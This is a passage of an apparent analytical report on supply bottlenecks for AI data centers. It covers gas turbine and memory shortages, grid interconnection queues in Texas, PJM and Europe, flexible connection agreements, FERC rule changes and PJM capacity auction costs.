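Jaffe gives both figures for Mitsubishi, the higher one for large-frame turbines. Together the three companies still have almost 220 GW to deliver, nearly twice the data center capacity the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. Many of their customers have nothing to do with AI. GE Vernova's latest orders included some from Brazil and Qatar, and six of the ten large turbines Mitsubishi sold in the quarter will go to Japan.

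GE Vernova's figures also allow a rough check for cancellations. The company began the quarter with 100 GW, signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW, which should have left 117 GW, but it reported 116 GW. Allowing for rounding, customers canceled at most about 3 GW. That is reassuring, but AI spending was booming that quarter, so the figures don't show what customers would do in a downturn.

GE Vernova was offering new customers delivery in 2031, which agrees with the IEA's five years. Strazik said the company had already sold more than half of its 2031 production. If it has also sold everything before then, the 116 GW amounts to about five years of output at roughly 23 GW a year, only slightly more than its present capacity. At that rate, the company could deliver everything it has promised without completing the expansion to 30 GW. Analyst Moses Sutton of BNP Paribas thinks it will go ahead with the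 full expansion only if future orders firm up.

Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years, compared with the IEA's five. Its 69 GW backlog would take about four and a half years to deliver at the 15 to 16 GW it expects to ship this year. But it shipped 6 GW in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would clear the backlog in just under three years. A buyer who ordered from Siemens Energy in August 2026 could receive a turbine in 2029 and have a plant running by the end of 2030, if construction went well. A turbine ordered from GE Vernova at the same time would arrive too late to meet that date. The IEA's figure fairly describes the longest queue but is too pessimistic for the market as a whole.

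Demand for gas turbines nevertheless remained high into the autumn. *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026), a German market report, counted 38 GW of new orders worldwide in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, and ranked Siemens Energy first. GE Vernova signed agreements for more gigawatts than Siemens Energy that quarter, so the ranking probably leaves out reservations. Another German market report, *GE Vernova* (2026), said the company's total orders reached $29.3 billion in the third quarter, up 96% from a year earlier on a like-for-like basis, and its backlog had grown by $20 billion since June. That brings the backlog to about $196 billion. In September, Strazik had expected it to pass $200 billion very early in 2027.

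Data centers seem to be pushing other buyers back in the queue. Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, said in August that a lot of capacity had gone to data centers and the United States over the previous quarters, and that many other customers had put off their decisions. A wealthy developer may therefore get a turbine sooner than the total backlog suggests, while a utility or factory that can't pay as much waits longer.

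Even so, turbine makers could not supply everything that developers have proposed. The planned American gas plants linked to data centers total about 180 GW, which would take the entire output of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy for five years at present rates. The onsite gas power that the IEA expects by 2030, at most 27 GW, is much more feasible because it would need less than a fifth of what the two companies can make in four years.

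Manufacturers have good reason not to build for all 180 GW. The American market for gas turbines collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s, and GE and Siemens both cut thousands of power jobs in the late 2010s. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August that doubling production capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders. Strazik thinks the 2030s could be even better for his company than this decade, according to 金融界, but he has said he needs more time before he can discuss contracts for 2032.

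### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can deliver data to it. High-bandwidth memory delivers data faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right next to the processor, with thousands of connections between the two. Nearly all of it comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The IEA attributes the shortage to two factors that compound each other. The leading AI processor systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 gigabytes by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. As manufacturers shift capacity to this memory, makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers have to compete for the ordinary memory that remains.

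Memory has no public order book like GE Vernova's for turbines, so analysts track prices and inventories instead. According to the IEA, memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Inventories fell from almost four months of supply in late 2024 to around three weeks a year later. With so little in reserve, a problem at one factory would soon delay server deliveries. Memory is scarce, but these figures don't measure how long a particular buyer has to wait, since the largest AI companies usually arrange their supplies well in advance.

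Memory companies are rushing to build factories, which usually takes two years. A factory begun in late 2025, when stocks had fallen to three weeks of supply, would start up in late 2027. The research firm IDC expects the shortage to last at least until then, and the IEA adopted that date, a little over a year and a half after its April report. The shortage could last longer because new factories usually produce small volumes at first, while engineers reduce the number of faulty chips, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack.

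The companies also have an incentive to expand a little less than their customers would like, because previous booms ended badly. Memory from different suppliers is largely interchangeable, so prices crash when several new factories open at once. In the last slump, in 2022 and 2023, all three companies cut production.

Helium supply is another risk, because chip factories use the gas to cool equipment and prevent contamination. The IEA knows of no substitute that matches it for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Manufacturers kept working by using stocks and other suppliers, so the IEA treated the disruption as a possible cause of delay and did not change its outlook.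 A long interruption could hold up memory production even in a new factory.

### Substitutes, imports and tariffs

A developer who can't get a large turbine can buy many small ones. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, produce tens of megawatts each, and piston engines produce less. Both are quicker to install, and a few can start supplying power before the rest arrive. GE Vernova's orders shifted toward small and aeroderivative turbines in the third quarter of 2025, according to StatementDog, and managers said they were planning their production to match orders.

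The IEA calculates that an onsite gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand, to allow for breakdowns and rapid changes in load. A 500 MW site would therefore need 13 to 17 turbines of 50 MW each. Small turbines cost more per gigawatt than a large combined-cycle plant, which uses exhaust heat to make steam and generate more power. They also generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for a company with tens of billions of dollars of chips waiting for power.

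Developers can also buy turbines from retired power plants and have specialists refurbish them, or rebuild an old transformer with new windings. Either can save a single project years. But the supply of used equipment depends on how many plants are closing, and a grid operator that is short of power will try to keep old plants open, so refurbishment won't add much to the total available worldwide.

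Standard designs have more potential, especially for transformers. Utilities have traditionally specified their own voltages, dimensions and fittings, so a factory has to prepare new drawings for each order. If several large buyers accepted the same design, the factory could repeat it, order parts in bulk and redirect a finished transformer to another buyer when one customer's site was late. Technology companies build many similar data centers, so they are well placed to standardize equipment on their own side of the substation, but they have less influence over the equipment the utility owns.

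The other obvious remedy is to import transformers. The United States already buys most of its large ones abroad, and tariffs raise their price. A hypothetical site that imports $50 million of transformers at a 25% tariff would pay an extra $12.5 million. By the IEA's figures, a 500 MW AI data center costs $20 billion to $25 billion including its computers, so the tariff would add less than 0.1%, too little to make a developer cancel the project.

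Tariffs matter more to manufacturers and to utilities, which have no such expensive chips to wait for. According to StatementDog, GE Vernova expected tariffs to cost it $300 million to $400 million in 2025, which is less than 2% of the orders it took in the last quarter of that year alone. Because customers are competing for turbines, it can pass much of the cost on to them. Tariffs on steel and copper are less helpful to a company that wants to build transformers in the United States, because they raise the price of its materials. If buyers in other countries pay just as well and there is no tariff, foreign manufacturers have a reason to sell there first.

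### When each shortage could ease

The memory shortage could plausibly ease first. If the factories begun in late 2025 open on schedule, supply should start to improve in late 2027 and improve noticeably during 2028. The main uncertainty is demand, since AI companies could put more memory in each server and keep memory scarce even as production rises.

Based on Prolec's timetable, 2028 is a reasonable estimate for when new factory capacity will start to shorten waits for large transformers, though this is only one company's plan and others may be earlier or later. If the wait fell to 18 months by the middle of 2028, a transformer ordered then would arrive at the end of 2029, in time for a data center opening in 2030. Data centers due to open before then depend on transformers that their owners have already ordered or reserved. Switchgear supply could recover sooner because most switchgear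 is smaller and easier to produce in series, but the evidence for a date is weaker.

Turbines will probably stay scarce the longest. GE Vernova doesn't expect to complete its expansion until 2030 and has already sold more than half of its 2031 output, although Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi could ease the shortage somewhat before then. Cancellations would ease it faster than any new factory. If customers gave up a quarter of GE Vernova's 116 GW order book, they would free 29 GW, or more than a year of production. Utilities and factories that have been putting off their own orders would take some of those slots, so the queue would shrink by less than 29 GW.

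## Grid records on substations, transmission lines and queues

A developer that has reserved its transformers still needs permission to connect them to the grid, and usually has to wait while the utility builds part of it. New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Grid operators keep records of who has requested power and how far each request has progressed. These records are good evidence of how little of the requested capacity is close to a working connection, but much weaker evidence of how much of it anyone intends to build.

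### Connecting a 500 MW site

The developer of a 500 MW site starts by filing a request with the local utility. The form gives the location, the power needed each year as the halls open, and technical data on how the equipment reacts when the grid's voltage dips. This reaction matters to engineers because data centers protect their servers by switching to batteries and generators as soon as they detect a power disturbance. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch almost simultaneously, which left the grid with far more generation than it needed.

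The utility's computer model of the grid then shows whether any line or transformer would overload, voltages would stay within limits, and the system would stabilize after a fault. The results depend on which other projects the engineers assume will be built. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, used to study large sites one at a time, and each new request could invalidate the studies of projects further along. Repeating those studies added cost and made everyone wait longer (ERCOT, 2026). In PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, the study stage takes about two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

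Next, the developer and the utility settle who pays. The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its site. The cost of upgrading the shared network is harder to assign because a stronger line also helps other customers, and utilities have often spread that cost over everyone's bills. Developers in a hurry may prefer to pay for the upgrades themselves. The IEA reports that PG&E, a California utility, has cut its timeline for large customers from 18–22 months to 2–5 months if they fund the transmission work in advance. The shorter timeline presumably excludes construction, since a large substation takes more than two months to build.

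Substation design can only partly overlap with these negotiations, because the foundations, cable routes and protection settings depend on the exact transformers and breakers. A late change of supplier can force engineers to revise the design. Construction itself is fairly predictable.

A new transmission line is the least predictable part of the project. The utility has to propose a route, survey it for wildlife and archaeology, hold hearings, get a permit from a state or national regulator, and buy rights to cross each property, through compulsory purchase if an owner refuses. One lawsuit can delay the whole line. Crews then have to connect the new equipment to a working grid, which means switching off existing lines for days or weeks. Operators allow this mainly in spring and autumn, when demand is low, so a project that misses its slot by a month may have to wait half a year for the next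 one.

Utilities can sometimes get more out of the lines they already have. The IEA compares several ways to do it.

| Upgrade | Extra capacity | Time needed | Potential coverage worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating (adjusting a line's limit to the weather) | 20% to 30% | 1 to 2 years | 5% to 15% |
| Power flow control (steering current onto emptier lines) | 10% to 20% | 2 to 3 years | 10% to 20% |
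| Reconductoring (hanging better wires on existing towers) | 50% to 100% | 3 to 4 years | 1% to 5% |
| Raising a line's voltage | 100% to 200% | 4 to 7 years | 1% to 5% |
| New high-voltage line | Depends on the line | 7 years or more | Not given |

Most of these options could be in service by 2030 if utilities started in 2027, whereas a new line generally could not. Dynamic line rating is the cheapest option but also the least dependable for a data center. Wind cools a wire and lets it carry more current, so the method adds the least capacity on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners are running hardest.

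### What the 2,500 GW contains

Most of the more than 2,500 GW of projects that the IEA reports as stalled in grid queues would supply or store electricity. At least 1,700 GW is renewable generation and more than 600 GW is batteries, while data centers account for at least 150 GW, or about 6% of the total. The IEA counts only projects at an advanced stage, meaning late in the process or under review, and leaves out early requests and those it considers unlikely to go ahead.

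A wind farm and a data center can wait for the same transmission line, the wind farm to send power out and the data center to draw it. In a region with more wind power than its lines can export, a new data center could relieve congestion by using the power locally, but near a crowded city it would make congestion worse. Building everything in the generation queue would therefore help some data centers but not others.

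The IEA's count of 150 GW is still larger than the 120 GW it expects data centers to add worldwide by 2030. The count is from 2025 and looks outdated. By July 2026, Texas alone had about 205 GW of large projects with enough completed study work to enter its next review, and most large requests there come from data centers. The IEA may also use a stricter test than Texas does.

According to the IEA, grid congestion puts one fifth of the global data center buildout at risk of delay. One fifth of 120 GW would be 24 GW, close to the 26 GW gap between the agency's Headwinds and Base Cases in 2030, though the match may be a coincidence. A project at risk of delay may still open on time or only a few months late.

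### Why queues overstate demand

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data center and doesn't know which utility can connect it first, so it files requests with five of them, adding 2,500 MW to their queues. When it chooses one utility and withdraws the other four requests, only 20% of the requested capacity goes ahead, even though the developer builds everything it planned.

The IEA estimates from utilities' data that only around 20% of American data center requests lead to a connection in the short to medium term. In Australia, the consultancy Oxford Economics expects 8 GW out of 44 GW to enter service, in a study commissioned by Amazon's cloud business. In Brazil, developers had requested more than 26 GW by November 2025, but only 6 GW was under review or at a late stage.

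Some of the missing 80% is duplicate requests, and some is speculation by people who hope to sell a site with a place in the queue. Other developers request more capacity than they need so that they can expand later. The records rarely show which requests are which, so a 20% completion rate doesn't mean that four out of five data centers fail.

A low deposit encourages all three habits. ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, charges a refundable $1 million deposit for data center requests of 50 MW or more. A 500 MW AI site costs at least $20 billion, including its computers, so the deposit is at most 0.005% of the budget. It might deter someone without funding for a project, but probably not a company that is comparing five states.

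Long contracts are a stronger test of whether a project is real. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has proposed that very large customers commit for 14 years to pay for at least 85% of the network capacity and 60% of the generation they asked for, whether they use it or not. A developer could not sign five such contracts for one project. But smaller data center companies with real projects may be unable to sign even one.

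The German grid operator Amprion began charging €50,000 to process each application, and it reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. The same fee would probably remove fewer AI projects, because data centers cost far more than batteries.

### Texas sorts its queue

Texas has the most detailed public records. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 474 GW of large sites seeking connection, about 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's record demand, set in August 2023, is 85.5 GW. The IEA cited 160 GW of Texas requests in April, a figure that was far out of date within months.

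In "Henry", an article in *Large Load Update*, a reliability engineer describes an ERCOT presentation showing that demand under study in the queue rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in 11 months. He dates the presentation to October 2026, but the figures fit October 2025 much better. Eighty of the projects were larger than 1 GW, and most developers hoped to start up by mid-2028.

ERCOT's report for April 2026, quoted in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, divides the queue by stage.

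| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 GW |
| Running | 5.9 GW |

Nearly three quarters of the requested capacity had not reached the first serious step, and a little over 1% was running. Applying the IEA's 20% rule to the June total would give about 85 GW of new data centers in Texas. That is as much as the state's record demand and far more than the 48 GW the agency expects the whole United States to add by 2030. The completion rate in Texas will almost certainly be lower than 20%, at least this decade.

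ERCOT's forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but the grid operator says the forecasts are wrong because of the flood of data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a different way to handle large sites that need more than 75 MW. ERCOT will study eligible projects in batches, starting with Batch Zero, and divide the available transmission capacity among the projects in each batch. Each project will receive an allocation for every year from 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by the operator's chief executive to state legislators. A 500 MW site might be allowed 100 MW in 2028, 300 MW in 2030 and the rest in 2032. Developers will also learn what they have to pay, and utilities will get a list of the lines and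 substations to build.

Applicants had until 10 July to submit their studies and data. The preliminary results as of 28 July show how a readiness test affects a queue.

| Preliminary status | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible to share whatever capacity remains | 127 | 114 GW |
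| Excluded for lack of a computer model of the site | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

Well over half of the capacity failed the first test, much of it presumably because the projects were new. The excluded developers have not withdrawn and can apply for the next batch from summer 2027. The five groups add up to 498 GW, more than the June total, but the new rules have made it much easier to see which part of that capacity matters.

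The 65 GW in the first row matters most because it comes from the most advanced projects. These are also smaller, averaging about 430 MW, compared with 900 MW for projects whose developers hope to share the remaining capacity. Even this 65 GW exceeds the IEA's forecast for the whole country, although some of the sites aren't data centers and some will open after 2030. Developers will face a stricter test around June 2027, when they have to post financial security and prove that they control their land.

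On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott directed ERCOT to verify data center projects before advancing them, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). ERCOT then postponed telling applicants how it had classified them, which it had planned to do on 7 August. It said it would complete the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In late November, ERCOT was still updating the forms for large sites, and its *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step to complete before final classifications. Before the pause, ERCOT had planned to announce allocations in spring 2027 and the final transmission plan that autumn.

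The governor's order halted connections for projects in the queue, as press reports said, but the cause was doubt about the projects. The order is not evidence that Texas has run out of grid capacity. The allocations will provide the first real measurement of whether the grid has room.

### Northern Virginia and PJM

No comparable total exists for PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM has no queue for large customers, who apply instead to their local utilities. The utilities report expected growth to PJM once a year (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). Twelve utilities, including Dominion, presented their figures in September.

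PJM tightened the rules for these reports in 2026. Utilities must now ask customers whether they have filed the same request elsewhere. For the next few years of the forecast, utilities need a firm commitment, such as a signed contract for electric service or construction, while later projects count as less certain. These rules should remove many duplicates, but a developer can still file in Texas or Ohio under a different company name, and customers have little reason to disclose requests they have filed elsewhere. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to independently assess AI demand and shortages of power and materials. The next forecast is due in January 2027.

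In 2022, Dominion stopped new connections for several months in part of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, because its transmission lines could not carry more power to the data centers there. It resumed them gradually as it reinforced the network. In 2024, the company warned that sites needing more than 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a connection. DCD reported that the county's board voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications, but that was a land-use decision.

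The seven-year wait in Virginia is consistent with the IEA's estimate of how long a new high-voltage line takes. It also helps explain why developers file connection requests in so many places, since a company that needs power by 2029 can't rely on one utility.

### Rationing in Ireland, the Netherlands and Great Britain

The Irish grid operator EirGrid has restricted new data center connections in the Dublin area since 2021 because of congestion, according to the IEA. Dublin is the clearest case of a city where the grid has held back the industry's growth. The restriction has lasted longer than it takes to build two data centers in succession.

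In December 2025, the Irish regulator CRU ruled that each new data center connecting to the grid must provide generation or storage that operators can call on, equal to the most power the site may draw from the grid. Each must also get at least 80% of its annual electricity from renewable sources in Ireland. Large companies can afford the generation or storage, but they have to wait behind existing orders for turbines, and meeting the requirement doesn't by itself add capacity to the transmission lines into Dublin.

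The electricity grid is congested across much of the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator is deciding who should connect first. Projects that relieve congestion have top priority, followed by those that serve security, such as hospitals, and then basic needs, such as housing and schools. An ordinary data center fits none of these groups, but it could qualify for the first by installing a large battery and running it to relieve congestion.

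Britain's government lets AI data centers of 100 to 500 MW reserve connection points if it considers them strategically important, and lets their developers build substations and high-voltage lines themselves. It expects wider reforms to free about 100 GW from the queues, more than is connected to the transmission network today. Much of that is generation and storage, so a good part of the benefit will go to power plants. The right to build substations and lines may matter more for data centers, because a developer with money can then hire its own crews.

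None of these policies adds much grid capacity by itself. When a British AI site moves up the connection queue, a factory or housing estate has to wait longer, unless the AI site replaced a project that would never have been built.

### Flexible connection

Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside the busiest hours of the year. A data center that agrees to use less power during the busiest hours can therefore connect before the utility finishes reinforcing the grid. These contracts are called non-firm connection agreements. Some fix the hours in advance, and others let the grid operator cut the site's supply whenever a line is close to its limit, usually without compensation.

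The best-known estimate of how much this could achieve in the United States comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region and assumed it would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's past seasonal peak. For example, if a grid had peaked at 50 GW and gained 2 GW of data centers, the data centers would have to cut back only when everyone else used more than 48 GW.

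The researchers found room for 76 GW if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their annual electricity, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. A 0.5% cut would affect roughly 177 hours a year, but in nearly 90% of those hours the customers could keep at least half their power. Even 76 GW is well above the IEA's 48 GW forecast for the country.

The study compared total demand with past peaks but did not model transmission lines, a limit the researchers acknowledge. A region may therefore have gigawatts to spare while the substation near a proposed site has none. The study also estimates the spare room in Texas at about 10 GW for a 0.5% cut, which is small compared with the 205 GW of projects eligible for Batch Zero. The result also depends on having enough power plants to meet the old peak again, which engineers study separately.

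Operators are nevertheless putting the idea into practice. Texas lets a data center connect before all the new lines are ready if ERCOT can automatically reduce the site's power when nearby lines are congested. A developer with its own generators can also count them against the transmission capacity it needs. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central United States, offers a 90-day study for large sites that accept power cuts or bring their own generation. Federal regulators have approved its non-firm service, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

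Tests on AI hardware have been small. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent work. The test shows that the software works, but the cluster used well under 1 MW, so it is weak evidence that a campus a thousand times larger could do the same. That year, Google signed contracts with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce AI work when their grids are under strain.

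Developers object that idle chips are expensive. A crude calculation suggests that the cost depends on how often the grid operator cuts the site's power. Suppose a 500 MW site costs $20 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, or $4 billion a year. Losing 0.5% of its operating time would waste $20 million a year, which is trivial compared with the benefit of opening even a month earlier. The Dutch contract guarantees full capacity only 85% of the time, so the grid operator could in theory restrict the site for about 1,300 hours a year. Cutting all power for that long would waste $600 million a year. A company might still accept that to avoid a long wait, though it would want to know how long the arrangement would last.

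How long a data center goes without grid power also depends on the order in which operators cut customers off. Britain's National Grid cuts off the most recently connected customer first. Each new arrival therefore lowers the risk for older customers, and the last data center to join a crowded area could lose power for far more hours than average. Backup generators would keep the servers running, but many sites have air permits that limit how long they can use diesel outside emergencies.

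Demand for flexible contracts already exceeds the capacity they free. The Dutch grid operator TenneT estimates that new rules on flexibility will free 9 GW, but by April 2025 developers had applied for more than 70 GW. Worldwide, the IEA thinks non-firm agreements could free enough capacity for 750 to 900 GW of queued projects. If data centers received a share proportional to their 6% of the queue, they would get about 50 GW, a large contribution to the 120 GW expected by 2030. The IEA makes no such split, and the share could be higher or lower depending on where the data centers are.

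### US federal rules on large connections

States have traditionally decided how customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. A very large data center affects both. In October 2025, the Department of Energy directed FERC to start a process that would speed up large connections and reduce the cost of grid upgrades.

On 18 June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules for large customers appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). It told the operators to fix the rules, which was less than the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The decision does not cover most of the Texas grid, because that grid is largely separate from its neighbors and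 outside FERC's authority.

FERC has since shown that it won't accept every form of flexibility. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation, on the grounds that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Contracts that data centers sign voluntarily have a better chance of approval, since FERC has also found that customers willing to limit their use should have a choice of suitable services.

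On 16 November, the operators filed their new proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that several focused on flexibility, customers that bring their own capacity, and showing who causes which costs. PJM's proposal is the most ambitious. It would study power plants and large customers together in one year, require money and proof of readiness earlier, and offer flexible customers an interim service while utilities build the upgrades. State regulators would also see how much each data center adds to transmission costs, so they could bill its owner.

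Some of the customers that PJM wants to help oppose the plan. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate electricity buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the plan would slow both new generation and new connections. In a joint study, a canceled power plant could change the results for the data centers in the same group. Separate studies of power plants and data centers have the same weakness, but it only becomes apparent later.

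PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by the middle of March 2027. If FERC agrees and the first one-year study starts that spring, developers would have results in spring 2028. A site beside a substation with spare capacity could open by 2030. O'Sullivan estimates that construction takes four to six years, so a site that needed a new substation would probably open in 2032 or later.

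## Power system studies of dependable generation

A data center with a finished substation still relies on power plants on the grid. For most of the year, the grid has more than enough plants. Any shortage comes during a few days of extreme heat or cold, when homes and offices use the most electricity and data centers keep running as usual.

### Demand at every hour

Data center operators typically want power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time, which allows between five minutes and half a minute of interruption a year. Grids in rich countries fail for a few minutes to ten hours a year, so operators cover the gaps with batteries and backup generators. According to the IEA, a data center's average demand is 75% to 90% of its peak, so it needs almost as much power at night as in the afternoon.

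Steady demand can be good for a grid with spare capacity, because power plants that run for more hours spread their fixed costs over more electricity. But solar farms produce nothing at night, and batteries need hours of low demand to recharge. As data centers raise demand during those hours, the grid needs more plants that can run for days at a time.

The simplest test of whether a region has enough dependable generation is the reserve margin, which is the dependable capacity in excess of the year's peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A hypothetical region with a 100 GW peak and 115 GW of dependable capacity has a margin of 15%. If developers add 5 GW of data centers that run through the peak, the margin falls to 9.5%, and the region needs another 5.75 GW of dependable capacity to restore it.

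The margin a region needs depends on its weather and how often its plants break down, so 15% may be more than enough in one region and too little in another. Planners therefore simulate thousands of possible years, combining hourly weather and demand with random plant failures, and count the days when supply falls short. The usual American standard allows one such day in ten years. If the simulations produce more, planners raise the target margin until the region meets the standard.

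Power system studies discount each plant for the chance that it won't be available when supply is tightest. A 400 MW gas plant with a 75% rating counts as 300 MW. A solar farm of the same size may count for very little where shortages are most likely before sunrise on winter mornings.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM buys its reserves at auction. Power plant owners offer to be available in a future year, and PJM pays a price per megawatt to those it accepts. Because PJM serves Northern Virginia, its auctions are the best public test of whether generation is keeping up with demand from data centers.

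In its July 2026 auction, PJM secured 138,318 MW of capacity, after discounting, for the year starting in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). Howland (2026) reports that the price hit the regulatory cap and the reserve shortfall grew. The previous auction, in December 2025, left PJM about 6.6 GW short of its target. PJM bought roughly 4 GW more this time but the shortfall still grew, so its target must have risen by more than that.

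The December purchases left PJM with a reserve margin of about 15%, compared with a target of 20%. PJM still expected to have more capacity than peak demand, so a shortfall like this does not make blackouts certain, but it leaves less protection against them than the one-day-in-ten-years standard requires.

| Year of supply, starting in June | Main price per MW per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
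| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | About $325 | About $16.4 billion |

The last row is an estimate. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, puts the cost of the last four auctions at $63.6 billion, and subtracting the first three leaves $16.4 billion for the July auction. The company attributes nearly half of the four-auction total to data centers, including $6.3 billion of the July cost, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. That is about 38% of the July cost.

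The dollar figures understate how much data centers have tightened supply, because once the price reaches the cap, further demand increases the shortfall rather than the price. The lower share in July therefore doesn't mean that data centers are putting less strain on the grid.

The high prices also have causes other than data centers. The IEA points to long delays in connecting new power plants and to a rule change that lowered the ratings of some gas plants. Monitoring Analytics itself found that PJM introduced its new auction design before fully testing it. PJM's demand forecast may also include duplicate requests that developers made for the same data center in different places. Its latest projection for 2026 was lower than a year earlier, although its long-term projections kept rising.

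Higher prices should in principle persuade companies to build power plants, but Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the July result showed the system failing to bring in new capacity. PJM has asked FERC to approve an additional "backstop" auction to fill the gap. PJM said that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is about half the capacity PJM secured in July.

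In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). A lower forecast would make the auction cheaper, but it would make the grid more reliable only if the excluded data centers brought their own supply, agreed to cut their use at the peak, or were never built.

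### From the auction price to a household bill

PJM charges each electricity supplier for capacity according to how much its customers use when demand is highest, and the supplier recovers the cost through its rates. For example, if a household uses 3 kW at the peak, with its air conditioner running, its capacity costs about $2.60 a month at $29 per megawatt per day and almost $30 a month at $325. If data centers account for 38% of the July cost, their share of the higher monthly charge is about $11.

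Few households' bills will rise by the full $27. Many utilities buy power for their customers in stages over several years, which spreads out the increase. Utilities that own power plants also earn more when the auction price rises, and regulators can make them return some of that money to customers. In its August filing, PJM said its backstop plan would succeed only if states protected retail customers from costs that others should pay.

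Capacity charges are also only one part of the bill. The IEA compared American states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices generally did not rise more in states where electricity demand grew faster. The comparison ends before the steep rise in PJM's capacity prices, and statewide averages can hide increases around a cluster of data centers. It shows that new demand does not have to raise prices where there are spare plants, but PJM no longer has them.

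### Expected fuel mix by region

The power plants that will serve data centers differ greatly between regions. Kitson reports that in the WEO, natural gas supplies around 60% of the electricity for American data centers by 2030. Coal supplies nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China, and renewables supply around 70% for data centers in the European Union.

Worldwide, the IEA's April report put renewables at 360 TWh and gas at around 340 TWh in 2030. Nuclear power would provide almost 120 TWh, and coal about a fifth of the total.

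These figures cover a whole year, so wind and solar may not be able to power Europe's data centers through a calm week in January, despite the 70% figure. Some companies now try to match their electricity use with low-emissions supply hour by hour instead of over the year. The IEA calculates that wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of a data center's hours at roughly the cost of ordinary annual contracts. Covering the remaining hours costs more, and those hours matter most for reliability.

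Keeping old coal plants open also provides dependable capacity immediately, without a new turbine or power line, but it raises emissions. Only regions that still have old plants can do this. American coal use rose in 2025 because gas became more expensive and owners, with federal support, closed coal plants more slowly, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

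### The Hormuz crisis and gas-based plans

The 2026 conflict in the Middle East showed how much gas-fired data centers depend on where their gas comes from. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships carry to countries without enough gas of their own. It also reports that average wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but barely changed in the United States.

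The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals can ship only so much, so a shortage abroad does not immediately deplete the domestic supply. That protection will weaken as companies build more terminals. New North American export projects helped importers through the crisis, but they also compete with data centers for gas.

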